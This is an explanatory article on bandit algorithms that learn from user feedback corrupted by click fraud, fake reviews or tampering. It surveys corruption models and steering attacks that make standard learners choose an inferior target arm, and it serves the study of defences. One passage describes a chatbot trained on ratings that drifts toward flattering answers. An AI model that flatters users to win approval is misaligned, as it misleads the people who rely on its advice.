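# Corrupted bandits: how false feedback misleads systems that learn from their users, and how to limit the damage

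## How a bandit algorithm learns from feedback

In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone chooses repeatedly from a fixed set of options and can learn how good each one is only by trying it. A bandit algorithm is a rule for making those choices. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes a gambler who faces a row of these machines and must decide where to put each coin. The statistician William Thompson studied the problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, where a doctor must choose a treatment for the next patient before the evidence is complete. Websites now use the same methods to pick adverts, headlines and search results. These systems learn from the reactions of outsiders, who can lie. The theory of corrupted bandits studies the harm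 caused by this false feedback, which depends on how the algorithm uses genuine feedback.

A news site has two headlines for the same story. Headline A is clicked by 50% of the visitors who see it and headline B by 30%, but the site does not know these rates. Each option, here a headline, is called an arm, and K is the number of arms. In each round, one visitor arrives, the site shows one headline, and it records a reward of 1 for a click or 0 for no click. The site never learns whether that visitor would have clicked on the other headline. The total number of rounds is called the horizon, T. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) also uses a news site to illustrate the basic, "stochastic" model, in which each arm's rewards come independently from a fixed distribution, so click rates do not change over time.

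The gap of an arm, written Δ, is the difference between the best arm's average reward and its own. B has a gap of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2; A, the best arm, has a gap of zero. Regret adds up the gaps of the arms that the learner chose:

R(T) = sum over all arms a of Δ(a) × n(a),

where n(a) counts the rounds in which the learner chose arm a. A site that flips a coin for each of 10,000 visitors shows B about 5,000 times and has a regret of 1,000 clicks. Its regret grows in proportion to T. A learner is any good only if its regret grows more slowly than that, because the loss per visitor then shrinks toward zero.

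The greedy rule, which shows each headline once and then always shows the one with the higher average so far, can settle permanently on the worse headline. With probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, the first visitor to see A does not click and the first to see B does. A's average is then 0 and B's can never fall back to 0, so the site never shows A again. This event alone loses the site an expected 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 clicks per visitor, however long it runs. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) gives the same reason for the greedy rule's linear regret. A learner therefore has to use some rounds to try an arm that currently looks worse (exploration) instead of using what it has already found out (exploitation).

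### Algorithms for steady click rates

Under epsilon-greedy, the site picks a headline at random with a small probability ε and otherwise shows the one with the higher average. If ε stays at 0.1, B appears in at least 5% of rounds forever, and the site loses 10,000 clicks over a million visitors. Shrinking ε over time avoids this. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual schedule as ε = min(1, cK/t) in round t, for some constant c. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T is roughly log T (the natural logarithm, here and throughout), the number of random rounds then grows only with log T, and so does the regret if c is large enough. But how large c must be depends on the gap, which the site does not know. A schedule that shrinks more slowly, like 1/t^(1/3), works without that knowledge, but the regret bound that *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*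 gives for it grows with T^(2/3).

Both schedules ignore the data: B receives its random showings whether it trails by a hair or hopelessly. Better rules take account of how reliable each average is. After n showings, a headline's observed click rate lies within

√(2 log T / n)

of its true rate, except with a probability of at most about 2/T⁴. This range is the arm's margin of error (the technical name is confidence radius). The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent observations strays from its expected value. For T = 10,000 the margin is 0.43 after 100 showings and 0.14 after 1,000. Halving it takes four times the data.

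The upper confidence bound algorithm, UCB, adds the margin to the average and shows the headline with the highest sum. Suppose A has 48 clicks from 100 showings and B has 6 from 20. A's sum is 0.48 + 0.43 = 0.91 and B's is 0.30 + 0.96 = 1.26, so the site shows B even though its average is lower. If B's average stays at 0.30, the site keeps showing B until it has had 50 showings, when its sum drops below A's. UCB therefore shows an arm either because its average is high or because the site has little data on it.

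Why does this keep regret low? Suppose that all the margins hold. A's sum is then at least its true rate of 0.5. Whenever the site shows B, B's sum is at least as high as A's, so it is also at least 0.5. But B's sum can exceed B's true rate by at most two margins: one because the average may be that much too high, one because the rule adds it. B's gap is therefore at most twice B's margin of error, and solving for n gives

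n(B) ≤ 8 log T / Δ².

For 10,000 visitors, that is about 1,840 showings of B, or 368 lost clicks. For a million visitors, it is about 2,760 showings and 553 lost clicks. A hundred times the traffic increases the loss by only half, while the coin-flipping site's loss would grow from 1,000 clicks to 100,000. The logarithm comes from the margin of error, which has to be slightly wider to hold over more rounds.

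Seldin (2025) points out in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* that small differences between arms lead to more regret than large ones. If the gap Δ between two arms is halved, the learner needs four times as many showings to detect it. Each showing of the worse arm adds half as much regret, so the total doubles. This growth has a limit, because regret never exceeds Δ × T. For a given horizon T, the worst gap for two arms is of the order of √(log T / T), and the regret at that gap is about √(T log T).

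Active arm elimination, also called successive elimination, uses the same margins to decide when to drop an arm permanently. The site shows all remaining arms in turn. As soon as the difference between two averages exceeds the sum of their margins, it drops the arm with the lower average. With averages near 0.5 and 0.3, that happens once each margin has fallen to about 0.1, which for T = 10,000 takes roughly 1,840 showings of each headline. From then on the site shows only A, and regret stops growing. As with UCB, the site shows a bad arm on the order of log T / Δ² times.

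Thompson sampling, the method from 1933, replaces the margin with a probability distribution over each click rate. If the site starts by treating all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the distribution for a headline after some showings is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + clicks and 1 + non-clicks. In each round, the site draws one rate per headline from these distributions and shows the headline with the higher draw. Exploration decreases automatically as evidence accumulates. After 5 clicks in 10 showings for A and 3 in 10 for B, B still gets the higher draw about 19% of the time. After 50 in 100 for A and 30 in 100 for B, this happens about 0.2% of the time.

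Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that any algorithm that does reasonably well on every stochastic problem must, in the long run, try the worse arms at least a number of times proportional to log T. The condition excludes rules such as "always show A", which has no regret if A happens to be best. For click rates of 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, the bound in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* is about 12 log T showings of B, or about 170 in a million rounds. A version of Thompson sampling comes arbitrarily close to this bound.

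### When rewards follow no fixed pattern

All of this assumes that click rates stay constant. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi illustrate the opposite case, the adversarial bandit problem, with a rigged casino whose owner sets the payoff of every machine in every round, possibly with malicious intent. Because the arms have no true averages, regret is instead the total reward of the single arm that did best over the whole sequence, minus the learner's total, with both totals based on the rewards the owner set. The choice of benchmark matters for corrupted feedback because the arm that is best on falsified clicks may be the worst on genuine ones.

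If the gambler's rule has no randomness, an owner who knows it can predict each choice and set that machine to pay 0 and the other to pay 1. After T rounds the gambler has won nothing, while at least one of the two machines would have paid T/2 or more if played every round. UCB and active arm elimination are both predictable in this way.

EXP3 (for "exponential exploration-exploitation") therefore draws its arm at random, from probabilities that shift with the evidence. The version in *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) works with losses, where a loss is 1 minus the reward. Every arm starts with a weight of 1. In each round the learner

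1. draws an arm with probability p, which is the arm's weight divided by the sum of all weights;
2. observes the loss of that arm;
3. multiplies that arm's weight by exp(−η × loss / p) and leaves the other weights alone.

The learning rate η, which sets the size of the steps, is √(2 log K / (KT)).

The division by p is called importance weighting, and many of the algorithms that resist corruption depend on it. Without it, an arm that the learner rarely chose would look good simply because it had collected few losses. Suppose the site shows A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and a visitor who is shown B does not click. The loss is 1, but the learner records it as 1/0.2 = 5. In rounds where the site shows A, the learner records 0 for B. If B's loss were 1 in every round, the average entry would be 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 1, which is correct. The estimates are unbiased for any loss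 and any positive p, so on average the learner records the same losses as it would if it saw every arm in every round.

The price is noise. At p = 0.01 a single missing click counts as a loss of 100, and a falsified one counts for just as much. Seldin shows why the noise stays manageable in EXP3. The large entries belong to arms that the learner seldom draws, and if each arm's squared entry counts in proportion to that arm's probability, the expected total per round is at most K. A learner that really did see every arm would have a regret of at most √(2T log K). For EXP3 the bound is

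√(2KT log K),

so seeing only one arm per round costs a factor of √K.

This guarantee holds for any sequence of rewards, as long as the adversary fixes each round's rewards before the learner draws. For two headlines, it limits the loss to 167 clicks over 10,000 visitors and 1,665 over a million. UCB's limits in the running example were 368 and 553. EXP3's guarantee is better up to a little above 70,000 visitors. Beyond that, UCB's is better by a growing margin, because its limit grows with the logarithm of the number of visitors, while EXP3's grows with the square root. No algorithm can do much better than EXP3 in the worst case. If one arm is better than the rest by only about √(K/T), T rounds are too few to find out which, and missing it loses a total reward on the order of √(KT).

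### Learning with context

Many sites know a visitor's location, device or other details before they choose a headline. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees this information, called the context, at the start of each round. It tries to learn a good policy, which is a rule that assigns an arm to each context. Suppose that A has a click rate of 0.8 among local readers and 0.2 among equally many others, while B has a click rate of 0.3 in both groups. Always showing A gets an average of 0.5 clicks per visitor, while showing A to locals and B to the others gets 0.55. With a handful of contexts, the site can run a separate copy of UCB for each. With thousands, this wastes data, and a common solution is to assume that the click rate is a linear function of numerical features, so that each reaction also informs the estimates for similar visitors. A false click then distorts those estimates too,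 even for visitors who have never seen the headline. The basic model assumes that the site's choices do not affect which context comes next. If they do, the problem belongs to reinforcement learning.

### Why early feedback counts for so much

To achieve logarithmic regret, a learner must settle on an arm after few observations and then try the others very rarely. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018), which is motivated by click fraud and fake reviews, identifies this as the weak point of UCB and active arm elimination. An adversary who corrupts on the order of log T early rounds can make active arm elimination drop the best arm. The learner then never tries that arm again, so it gets no honest feedback that could correct the mistake.

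Suppose the site in the running example expects a million visitors, and every early visitor shown A appears not to click, while every early visitor shown B appears to click. Active arm elimination drops A after showing each headline 111 times. Only about 130 of those 222 reactions have to be false, because the other visitors would have reacted that way anyway. The site then shows B to everyone else and loses about 200,000 clicks.

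UCB recovers more easily from false feedback because it never drops an arm for good. Starting from the same 222 reactions, it would return to A once B had been shown about 1,400 times, and honest clicks would then restore A's average. To keep the site away from A, a falsifier has to add more false reactions each time UCB returns to it, though it doesn't take many. Seldin asks students to break UCB with a sequence of rewards fixed in advance, and remarks that the algorithm is quite robust unless the sequence exploits knowledge of how it works. An attacker may well have that knowledge, because the standard algorithms are described in textbooks.

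As Lykouris and colleagues note, EXP3 is robust to such tricks, but it cannot take advantage of most feedback being regular. A site with a few lying visitors would therefore have regret of the order of √T even over long stretches in which nobody lies.

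## What counts as corruption, and how it is measured

The harm that lying visitors can do depends on how much they lie, so we need a way to measure the lying. The standard model comes from Lykouris and colleagues, whose main example is click fraud. An advertising platform learns from clicks which adverts to show. One advertiser can write a bot, a program that poses as a visitor, to run searches that bring up a rival's advert and never click on it. The rival's advert then looks unpopular, so the platform shows the first advertiser's more often. Fake reviews can mislead a site that recommends restaurants in the same way.

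In each round of the model,

1. the learner sets the probability of choosing each arm;
2. every arm produces a clean reward from its own fixed distribution;
3. the adversary, who knows these probabilities, the clean rewards and everything that happened in earlier rounds, replaces any of the rewards with other values between 0 and 1;
4. the learner draws an arm and observes that arm's altered reward.

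For the news site, the clean rewards in a round are whether the visitor would click on headline A and whether she would click on headline B. The site observes only one of the two, and the adversary may have falsified it.

The corruption in a round is the largest alteration to any arm. The budget C limits the total:

sum over all rounds t of the maximum over arms a of |altered reward(a, t) − clean reward(a, t)| ≤ C.

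A false or suppressed click counts as 1 unit of corruption. On a five-star scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, changing four stars to three counts as 0.25. Lykouris and colleagues also give a finer version, in which the regret from each inferior arm depends only on the alterations to that arm and to the best one. Fake praise for a mediocre restaurant then adds only to that restaurant's part of the regret bound.

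### Before or after the learner's choice

The adversary in this model is weak, because they must fix the alterations before the learner draws its arm. A strong adversary waits. In the protocol of Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, the learner chooses an arm, the adversary sees the choice and its clean reward, and only then does the adversary decide what the learner will observe. The budget of a strong adversary covers the chosen arm alone:

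sum over all rounds t of |altered reward − clean reward| for the arm chosen in round t ≤ C.

A strong adversary can need much less corruption than a weak one to achieve the same effect. In the two-headline example, A has a click rate of 0.5 and B has 0.3. Suppose the site uses epsilon-greedy with ε fixed at 0.1, and an adversary wants to lower A's apparent click rate by 0.2 over 100,000 rounds. That would bring A down to B's level, and slightly more would make B look better. A weak adversary does not know when the site will show A, so they have to suppress two in five of A's potential clicks throughout. This takes an average of 0.2 units of corruption per round, or 20,000 in total. A strong adversary needs to corrupt feedback only when the site shows A. Once B looks better, the site shows A only in some of the random rounds, about 5,000 of the 100,000, so the total corruption is about 1,000.

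A cleverer weak adversary can halve the total corruption, because altering two arms in the same round counts no more than altering one. The adversary swaps the visitor's reactions to A and B in 10% of all rounds, chosen from those in which the visitor would click on A but not on B. Both click rates become 0.4, and the total corruption is 10,000, still ten times the strong adversary's total.

Learners that use importance weighting are especially vulnerable to a strong adversary. Suppose EXP3 draws an arm with probability 0.01. A weak adversary who plans to turn a click on that arm into a non-click uses 1 unit of its corruption budget whether or not the learner draws the arm. The learner has a 1% chance of drawing it and recording a false loss of 100, so the false feedback adds 1 to the arm's recorded losses on average. A strong adversary waits until the learner has drawn the arm, then uses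 1 unit to add 100. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, identify this as the main obstacle to defending such learners.

*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difference in terms of how corruption is counted. A strong adversary could write down, before the draw, what it will do for each arm that might come up, so both adversaries can be treated as committing to a plan in advance. The strong budget counts only the corruption planned for the arm that is drawn, while the weak budget counts the largest corruption planned for any arm. For the same plan, the strong budget is therefore never larger than the weak one, so a regret bound stated in the strong budget gives a tighter guarantee than the same formula stated in the weak one.

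The two budgets are equal if the learner is predictable. An adversary who knows that UCB will show A next can falsify A's reward and leave B's alone, without seeing the choice. Wang and colleagues' argument that a weak adversary has to use its budget in all T rounds therefore applies only to learners that choose at random. Random choice is the usual defence against a weak adversary, but it fails against a strong one, who can cause up to K times as much additional regret with the same budget.

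Whether an attacker is closer to a weak or a strong adversary depends on how they access the feedback. Someone running a bot has to use up a visit before finding out which headline the site will show, so they are closer to a weak adversary. Someone who can edit the click log, or who controls software on real visitors' devices, is a strong adversary because they can wait until the site shows the headline they want to target.

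The names for adversaries vary between papers. Wang and colleagues call the adversary of Lykouris and colleagues "medium" and use "weak" for one who ignores the learner's past choices. The units of corruption vary too. In *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026), C is the number of corrupted rounds, so changing a rating by one star counts as much as changing it by four. Liu, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*, count changes to an arm's expected reward instead of changes to individual rewards. Suppose A's click rate is 0.5 and someone replaces every reaction to A with a fair coin toss. About half of the records are then wrong, which adds about 0.5 per round to C under the original definition. Under the definition of Liu, Wang and Fang, it adds nothing, because A's click rate is still 0.5. An adversary with the same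 C can therefore do at least as much harm under their definition.

### Regret in clean and in altered rewards

An adversary that changes the rewards a learner observes may or may not also change the rewards the learner earns. Lykouris and colleagues assume that the learner earns the altered rewards, and they define regret in those terms. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) measures regret in clean rewards instead, and gives an example that shows how much the two measures can differ.

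Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. In each round the adversary tosses a coin and swaps the two rewards if it lands heads. Over 10,000 rounds, the total corruption is about 5,000. Both arms now give 1 about half the time, so the learner can't tell them apart. If it chooses each equally often, it collects about 5,000 in altered rewards. Either arm alone would give about the same, so its regret measured in altered rewards is close to zero. In clean rewards it also collects about 5,000, but the better arm would have given 10,000, so its regret is about 5,000, as large as the corruption.

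This also explains why EXP3's guarantee is not enough. It holds for any sequence of rewards, but it applies to the altered ones. In the about 5,000 rounds without a swap, the learner falls 2,500 behind the better arm. It makes up that 2,500 in the rounds with a swap, because the better arm appears to give no reward. That gain is worthless to a platform that suffers click fraud. Gupta and colleagues therefore consider regret in altered rewards the wrong measure for fraud and fake reviews. They also consider counting only the uncorrupted rounds. This suits bots, since a bot's visit involves no reader whose click the site could have won or lost.

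In general the two kinds of regret differ by at most 2C, as Wang and colleagues note: the alterations can change the learner's total by at most C and the benchmark's total by at most C. Most published bounds contain a term proportional to C anyway, and there the choice affects only a constant factor. It matters for bounds that grow more slowly with C. Liu, Wang and Fang discuss one of the form

K log T / Δ + √(C × K log T / Δ),

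which its inventors proved for altered rewards. With two arms, a gap of 0.2, 100,000 rounds and C = 1,000, this comes to about 450 if one ignores constant factors. A rival bound for clean rewards, log² T / Δ + C, comes to about 1,660, which looks nearly four times worse. To convert the 450 to clean rewards, Liu, Wang and Fang add C, which makes it 1,450, and most of the advantage is gone.

Lykouris and colleagues define regret using altered rewards and then show, as an extension, that their guarantee also holds for clean ones. Even Liu, Wang and Fang mistakenly list them among those who define regret using clean rewards.

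### Other reasons why rewards look irregular

Corruption differs from the rigged casino, where the owner sets every payoff but the gambler sees what he really wins. Both can happen at once. Di and Gu study a setting in which an adversary chooses the clean rewards and a strong adversary then falsifies what the learner observes, as if the owner rigged the machines and someone else tampered with the display that shows the winnings. The false display cannot be treated as another payoff set by the owner, because the falsehood depends on which machine the gambler chose and does not change his real winnings.

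In some models, chance limits the false feedback instead of a budget. According to Gupta and colleagues' summary, *Corruption-Tolerant Bandit Learning* (Kapoor, Patel and Kar, 2019) assumes that each round is contaminated independently with the same probability η. In the paper's version with context, an adversary picks the rounds, but the share of false rounds so far may never exceed η. This cap rules out the early attacks to which standard learners are most vulnerable. With η at 5%, at most 11 of the first 222 reactions can be false, while tricking active arm elimination into dropping headline A took about 130 false reactions.

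Contamination at a fixed rate is also worse because the false share of the data never shrinks. A budget of 5,000 false clicks is 5% of 100,000 rounds but only 0.5% of a million, whereas a fixed rate of 5% produces 50,000 false clicks in a million rounds. *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, 2018) shows that, at a fixed rate, some uncertainty about the arms remains even with infinite data. If a share ε of the reactions to each of the two headlines is false, A's observed click rate can be as low as 0.5 × (1 − ε), and B's can be as high as 0.3 × (1 − ε) + ε. These are equal at ε = 1/6, so if a sixth or more of the reactions may be false, no amount of data can reliably reveal the better headline.

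Altschuler and colleagues want their learner to find the arm with the highest median, rather than to minimise regret. Their example is a survey of academic salaries in which some people misread the question or hide their income. If true salaries range from zero to a million dollars, 10% of false answers can shift the average by about $100,000, even if those answers stay within that range. The median moves much less. If the errors are unrelated to what people earn, it stays between the 44th and the 56th percentile of the honest answers. Respondents who lie because of what they earn can do more damage, but at most about twice as much. The median is no use for clicks, because it is 0 whether a headline's click rate is 1% or 49%.

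The false answers in such a survey could also be extremely large. *CRIMED* (2023) handles random contamination of any size, whereas altered rewards in the model of Lykouris and colleagues must stay between 0 and 1.

Very large rewards can also be genuine. An online shop that learns from revenue per visitor may earn most of its money from a handful of big orders. Statisticians call such rewards heavy-tailed. If the learner discards big orders as suspected corruption, it loses its most valuable data, but if it accepts them all, false ones can easily mislead it. Most research on corruption in contextual problems avoids this difficulty by assuming noise with few extreme values, according to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026), which addresses corruption and heavy-tailed rewards together.

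A change in readers' tastes changes the clean rewards themselves, so it doesn't count as corruption. Suppose headline A's click rate falls from 0.5 to 0.2 halfway through 100,000 rounds because the story has gone stale. Counting this drop as corruption would give a total of 0.3 × 50,000 = 15,000. A learner designed to withstand that much corruption would keep showing the headline long after readers had lost interest.

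Finally, the learner's own assumptions may be wrong. A site might assume that the click rate rises or falls steadily with a reader's age, when readers of about 40 click most. Liu and colleagues treat the distance between the truth and the best model of the assumed kind as a form of corruption. Research on such misspecified models has often measured this distance as T times the largest error in any round. If the error is 0.01 in each of 10,000 rounds, this measure and the budget C are both 100. If there is a single false click in 10,000 rounds, C is 1, but T times the largest error is 10,000. A guarantee based on the largest error is therefore fine for a model that is always slightly off, but worthless if even one click is false.

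### When it is unclear what the clean reward is

All these definitions rely on a clean reward that exists whether or not anybody tampers with it. Lykouris and colleagues count building work next door to a restaurant as corruption, though nobody means to deceive. If 80% of diners normally enjoy the restaurant and the noise cuts this to 50% for the next 3,000 diners, the building work uses up 900 of the corruption budget. A clean reward exists in this case, because the restaurant will be as good as before once the builders leave, but the bad reviews are true. If the site sends people elsewhere in the meantime, clean regret counts that as a mistake, even though those people have a better evening. Regret measured on the altered rewards is more suitable here, because those are the rewards diners actually get. If the noise comes from a new motorway instead, the old quality never returns, and the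 site should learn the new one.

Feedback from a sincere minority is harder to classify. Suppose that 90% of visitors click on A with probability 0.5 and on B with probability 0.3, while the other 10% never click on A and always click on B. The site records click rates of 0.45 for A and 0.37 for B. If the 10% are bots, the clean rates are 0.5 and 0.3, and showing B instead of A loses an average of 0.2 clicks each time. If they are people with unusual tastes, the recorded rates are the clean ones and the loss is 0.08. The recorded clicks are the same in both cases, so a learner can't distinguish them from clicks alone. Someone has to use other information to decide whose reactions count. If the site can recognise the people in this minority, say by their location, it can treat that as context and show them B.

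Honest users who reward flattery do not corrupt the feedback. Suppose a chatbot can answer questions about people's business plans either frankly or with praise, and 50% of users approve of the frank answer while 70% approve of the praise. If they all mean it and nobody alters their reports, C is zero. Praise is the best arm, and a good learner will soon give little else. Users never reported whether the advice helped, so there is no original report of helpfulness to restore. If we still define helpfulness as the clean reward, the discrepancy recurs with every flattering answer, and the budget grows in proportion to the number of such answers. An algorithm that tolerates a limited amount of false feedback doesn't solve this problem, which also affects real chatbots that learn from ratings. The operator would have to collect different feedback, for instance by asking users some weeks later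 whether the advice helped.

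## How little false feedback steers a standard learner

An adversary may want to promote a particular option, not just cause regret. For example, a seller may want a shop to recommend one product, or an advertiser may want a platform to show one advert. In a steering attack, the adversary falsifies feedback so that the learner chooses one inferior arm, the target arm, in almost every round. Researchers count the attack as a success if the total corruption and the number of rounds in which the learner chooses another arm both grow more slowly than T.

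Suppose a strong adversary wants the news site to show headline B, with its click rate of 0.3, instead of A, with 0.5. Whenever a visitor clicks on A, the adversary deletes the click, but they leave the feedback on B alone. A now appears to have a click rate of 0, so UCB faces an ordinary problem in which B is better by 0.3. It shows A at most 8 log T / 0.3² times, which is about 1,230 times in a million rounds. Half of those visitors would have clicked, so the adversary deletes at most about 610 clicks. The site shows B in all other rounds without interference, and gets almost 200,000 fewer clicks than if it had always shown A.

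Deleting a smaller share of the clicks on A requires more deletions in total. If the adversary deletes only half of them, A's click rate appears to be 0.25, just 0.05 below B's. UCB may then need 44,200 showings of A to tell the two apart, and the adversary may have to delete 11,000 clicks.

The adversary could also leave A alone and invent clicks on B. To lift B above 0.5, they would have to add more than 0.2 clicks per showing of B. If the attack works, the site shows B to nearly everyone, so this takes about 200,000 false clicks. Jun and colleagues give this as the reason for attacking the rivals instead. Lowering a rival requires false feedback only when the learner chooses that rival, on the order of log T times, whereas raising the target requires it in every round in which the attack succeeds, so the total is on the order of T.

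### Attackers who do not know the averages

Jun and colleagues study a strong adversary who can subtract any amount from a reward. Each clean reward is the arm's average plus noise of typical size σ. Unlike clicks, these rewards have no upper or lower limit. They measure the size of the attack by the total corruption.

An adversary who knows the averages can subtract from each rival its lead over the target, plus a small amount ε. Every rival then appears slightly worse than the target. A learner with logarithmic regret chooses each of them on the order of log T times, so the cost is of the order of

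log T × sum over rivals of (lead + ε).

Subtracting the same constant from every rival's reward works only if the constant exceeds the largest lead. Otherwise at least one rival still looks better than the target, and the learner settles on a rival.

Most attackers don't know the averages, but an adversary in this model sees the clean rewards and can estimate them. Against epsilon-greedy, Jun and colleagues' adversary subtracts just enough from a chosen rival to bring its observed average two margins of error below the target's. The target's average may be one margin too high at that moment and one margin too low later, so honest feedback can lower it by up to two margins. With this allowance the target keeps the highest average, and the learner chooses rivals only in its random rounds. If the probability of a random round shrinks like 1/t, the cost is of the order of

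(sum of the leads) × log T + σ × K × √(log T),

apart from factors that grow like log log T.

UCB is harder to hold in place, because the margin it adds eventually brings a neglected arm back. The adversary therefore pushes each rival down by a further distance D. UCB then chooses each rival at most

2 + 9σ² log T / D²

times. If D is about σ, the total cost is again of the order of log T. An adversary who knows the horizon can do better by making D proportional to σ√(log T). UCB then tries each rival only a handful of times, however long it runs, and the cost is of the order of Kσ√(log T). This hardly grows at all: √(log T) is 3.7 for a million rounds and 5.3 for a trillion.

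*Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2020) proves that no attack on UCB can succeed with much less corruption. By the end, UCB adds a bonus of the order of σ√(log T) to the average of a rival arm it has tried only once. To keep the target ahead, the adversary must have lowered that average by a similar amount. If UCB has tried the rival more often, the bonus is smaller, but moving the average takes more corruption. The total corruption is therefore always at least of the order of √(log T).

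Jun and colleagues simulated both attacks with two arms and normally distributed rewards. With a lead of 0.1 and σ = 0.1, epsilon-greedy chose the inferior target arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack. UCB chose the target in all but 2 of 10 million rounds. Without the attack, it chose the target in only 156. The adversary corrupted UCB's feedback mostly near the beginning, when a few large alterations dragged the better arm's average far down. Such alterations are impossible with clicks, because a false reward can't be lower than 0. The adversary therefore has to falsify more rounds, as in the example with the deleted clicks, but the number still grows only with log T.

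### Why good learners are easy to steer

These attacks exploit the low regret that all good learners have in common. If a learner's regret is at most R without corruption, a strong adversary with a budget of the order of R can make its regret grow in proportion to T. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) gives the core of the argument for learners such as EXP3, which are built for rewards that follow no fixed pattern. The argument also works for fixed click rates. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the target arm's average reward, ρ, is above 0.

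1. The learner's expected regret is at most R on every uncorrupted problem of the kind it is built for.
2. The adversary leaves the target's rewards alone and replaces every reward from a rival with 0.
3. The learner observes only the altered reward of the arm it chose. It would observe exactly the same in an uncorrupted problem in which the rivals really paid 0, so it makes the same choices as it would there.
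4. In that other problem, the target is the best arm and each choice of a rival loses ρ. The total loss is at most R, so the learner chooses rivals at most R/ρ times.
5. The adversary alters rewards only in those rounds, and by at most 1 each time. The total corruption is therefore at most R/ρ.
6. In all other rounds the learner chooses the target. If the target's gap is Δ, the learner's regret in clean rewards is at least Δ × (T − R/ρ).

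For any useful learner, R grows more slowly than T, so this last amount grows in proportion to T.

EXP3's guarantee still holds, but it applies to the altered rewards. With the two headlines and a million visitors, EXP3's regret on those rewards is at most 1,665, so it shows A at most 5,550 times on average. The adversary therefore deletes at most about 2,800 clicks, while the site loses nearly 199,000 clicks.

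Step 5 relies on the strong budget. Unless the learner is as predictable as UCB, the weak budget would also include the clicks on A that the adversary plans to delete in rounds when the site shows B. The total would then be about 500,000 in a million rounds.

The attack needs corruption of R/ρ, so a learner with lower regret takes less corruption to steer. Ma and Zhou also prove a lower bound. For regret of order T^α, with α between ½ and 1, an attack that works on every learner with such regret needs corruption of at least order T^α against some of them. Their upper bound also implies that an algorithm that doesn't know the corruption budget cannot both have regret R on clean feedback and withstand every strong adversary whose budget is a large multiple of R.

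The argument fails if the target gives no reward, because the adversary can't make a rival look worse than that. Ma and Zhou's adversary then raises the target's rewards slightly, by an amount that shrinks over time. Against EXP3, the most efficient version of this attack requires total corruption on the order of T^(3/4). In a simulation of a million rounds, the target's true reward was always the minimum and its rival's was always the maximum. EXP3 still chose the target in 92.4% of rounds, compared with 0.8% without an attack, but the total corruption was about 114,000. When the target's true reward was a steady 0.5, EXP3 chose it in 98.5% of rounds and the total corruption was only about 14,500.

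Ma and Zhou also attacked a version of EXP3 designed to withstand a given corruption budget. When the target's reward was 0.5, this version chose the target in 98.3% of rounds with the budget set to 1,000, and in 63.2% with the budget set to about 250,000. The attacks used total corruption of about 17,000 and 368,000 respectively. Both totals exceeded the budget that the algorithm was set to withstand, so the results don't contradict its guarantee, but they show how vulnerable the algorithm can be when the budget is set too low.

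A regret guarantee can also hold while a steering attack succeeds. Ma and Zhou give an example with two arms that differ by only 1/√T in every round. Over a million rounds, a shop that always recommends the worse of two such products loses 1,000 in total, which is within EXP3's guarantee, but the harm is much greater for the seller whose product never appears.

### Unknown algorithms and learning with context

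The six steps use only the learner's regret, so the adversary doesn't need to know which algorithm the learner runs. Liu and Shroff had already proposed such an attack in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2019). Their adversary estimates the clean averages. Whenever the learner chooses a rival, the adversary subtracts from the rival's feedback the largest plausible value of its lead over the target, which is the difference between the two observed averages plus both margins of error. Liu and Shroff state that this steers any learner with logarithmic regret, with a total change to the feedback of order log T. In their simulations, the attack needed a slightly larger total change than Jun and colleagues' tailored attack on epsilon-greedy and a much larger one than their attack on UCB.

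*Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020) questions whether the proof covers every algorithm. The adversary subtracts less as its estimates improve, so the rival's altered average drifts. If a learner's guarantee assumes fixed averages, the guarantee may not hold under this drift, and then step 3 no longer leads to step 4. Garcelon and colleagues instead replace every reward from a rival with random noise around zero, which has the same distribution in every round. This restores the argument and makes the attack harder to notice. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) shows that a statistical test for changes in distribution can often expose the attacks of Jun and colleagues and of Liu and Shroff.

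Garcelon and colleagues mainly study contextual bandits with linear rewards. The adversary wants the learner to show the target to every visitor, including those who like it least. In the earlier example, local readers click on A with probability 0.8 and on B with probability 0.3. An adversary who deletes the clicks on A makes B look better than A for locals as well as for everyone else.

According to the abstract, the amount of false feedback needed to steer LinUCB, a version of UCB for linear rewards, grows with log T. The paper's bound for the attack with random noise grows with the square of log T, still far less than T. In 40 simulated problems of a million rounds each, LinUCB and three other algorithms chose the target in more than 97% of rounds on average. With data from real ratings of jokes and films, the average was above 94%. The lowest figure was 77%, for a linear version of Thompson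 sampling.

### Attackers who can only add records

All these attacks require someone who can read and edit real users' feedback in every round. Jun and colleagues consider large systems that record choices and rewards separately and join them later, which gives an intruder a chance to intervene. Garcelon and colleagues concede that authentication and encryption generally protect such channels. A restaurant owner can't rewrite other people's reviews but can open false accounts and post new reviews.

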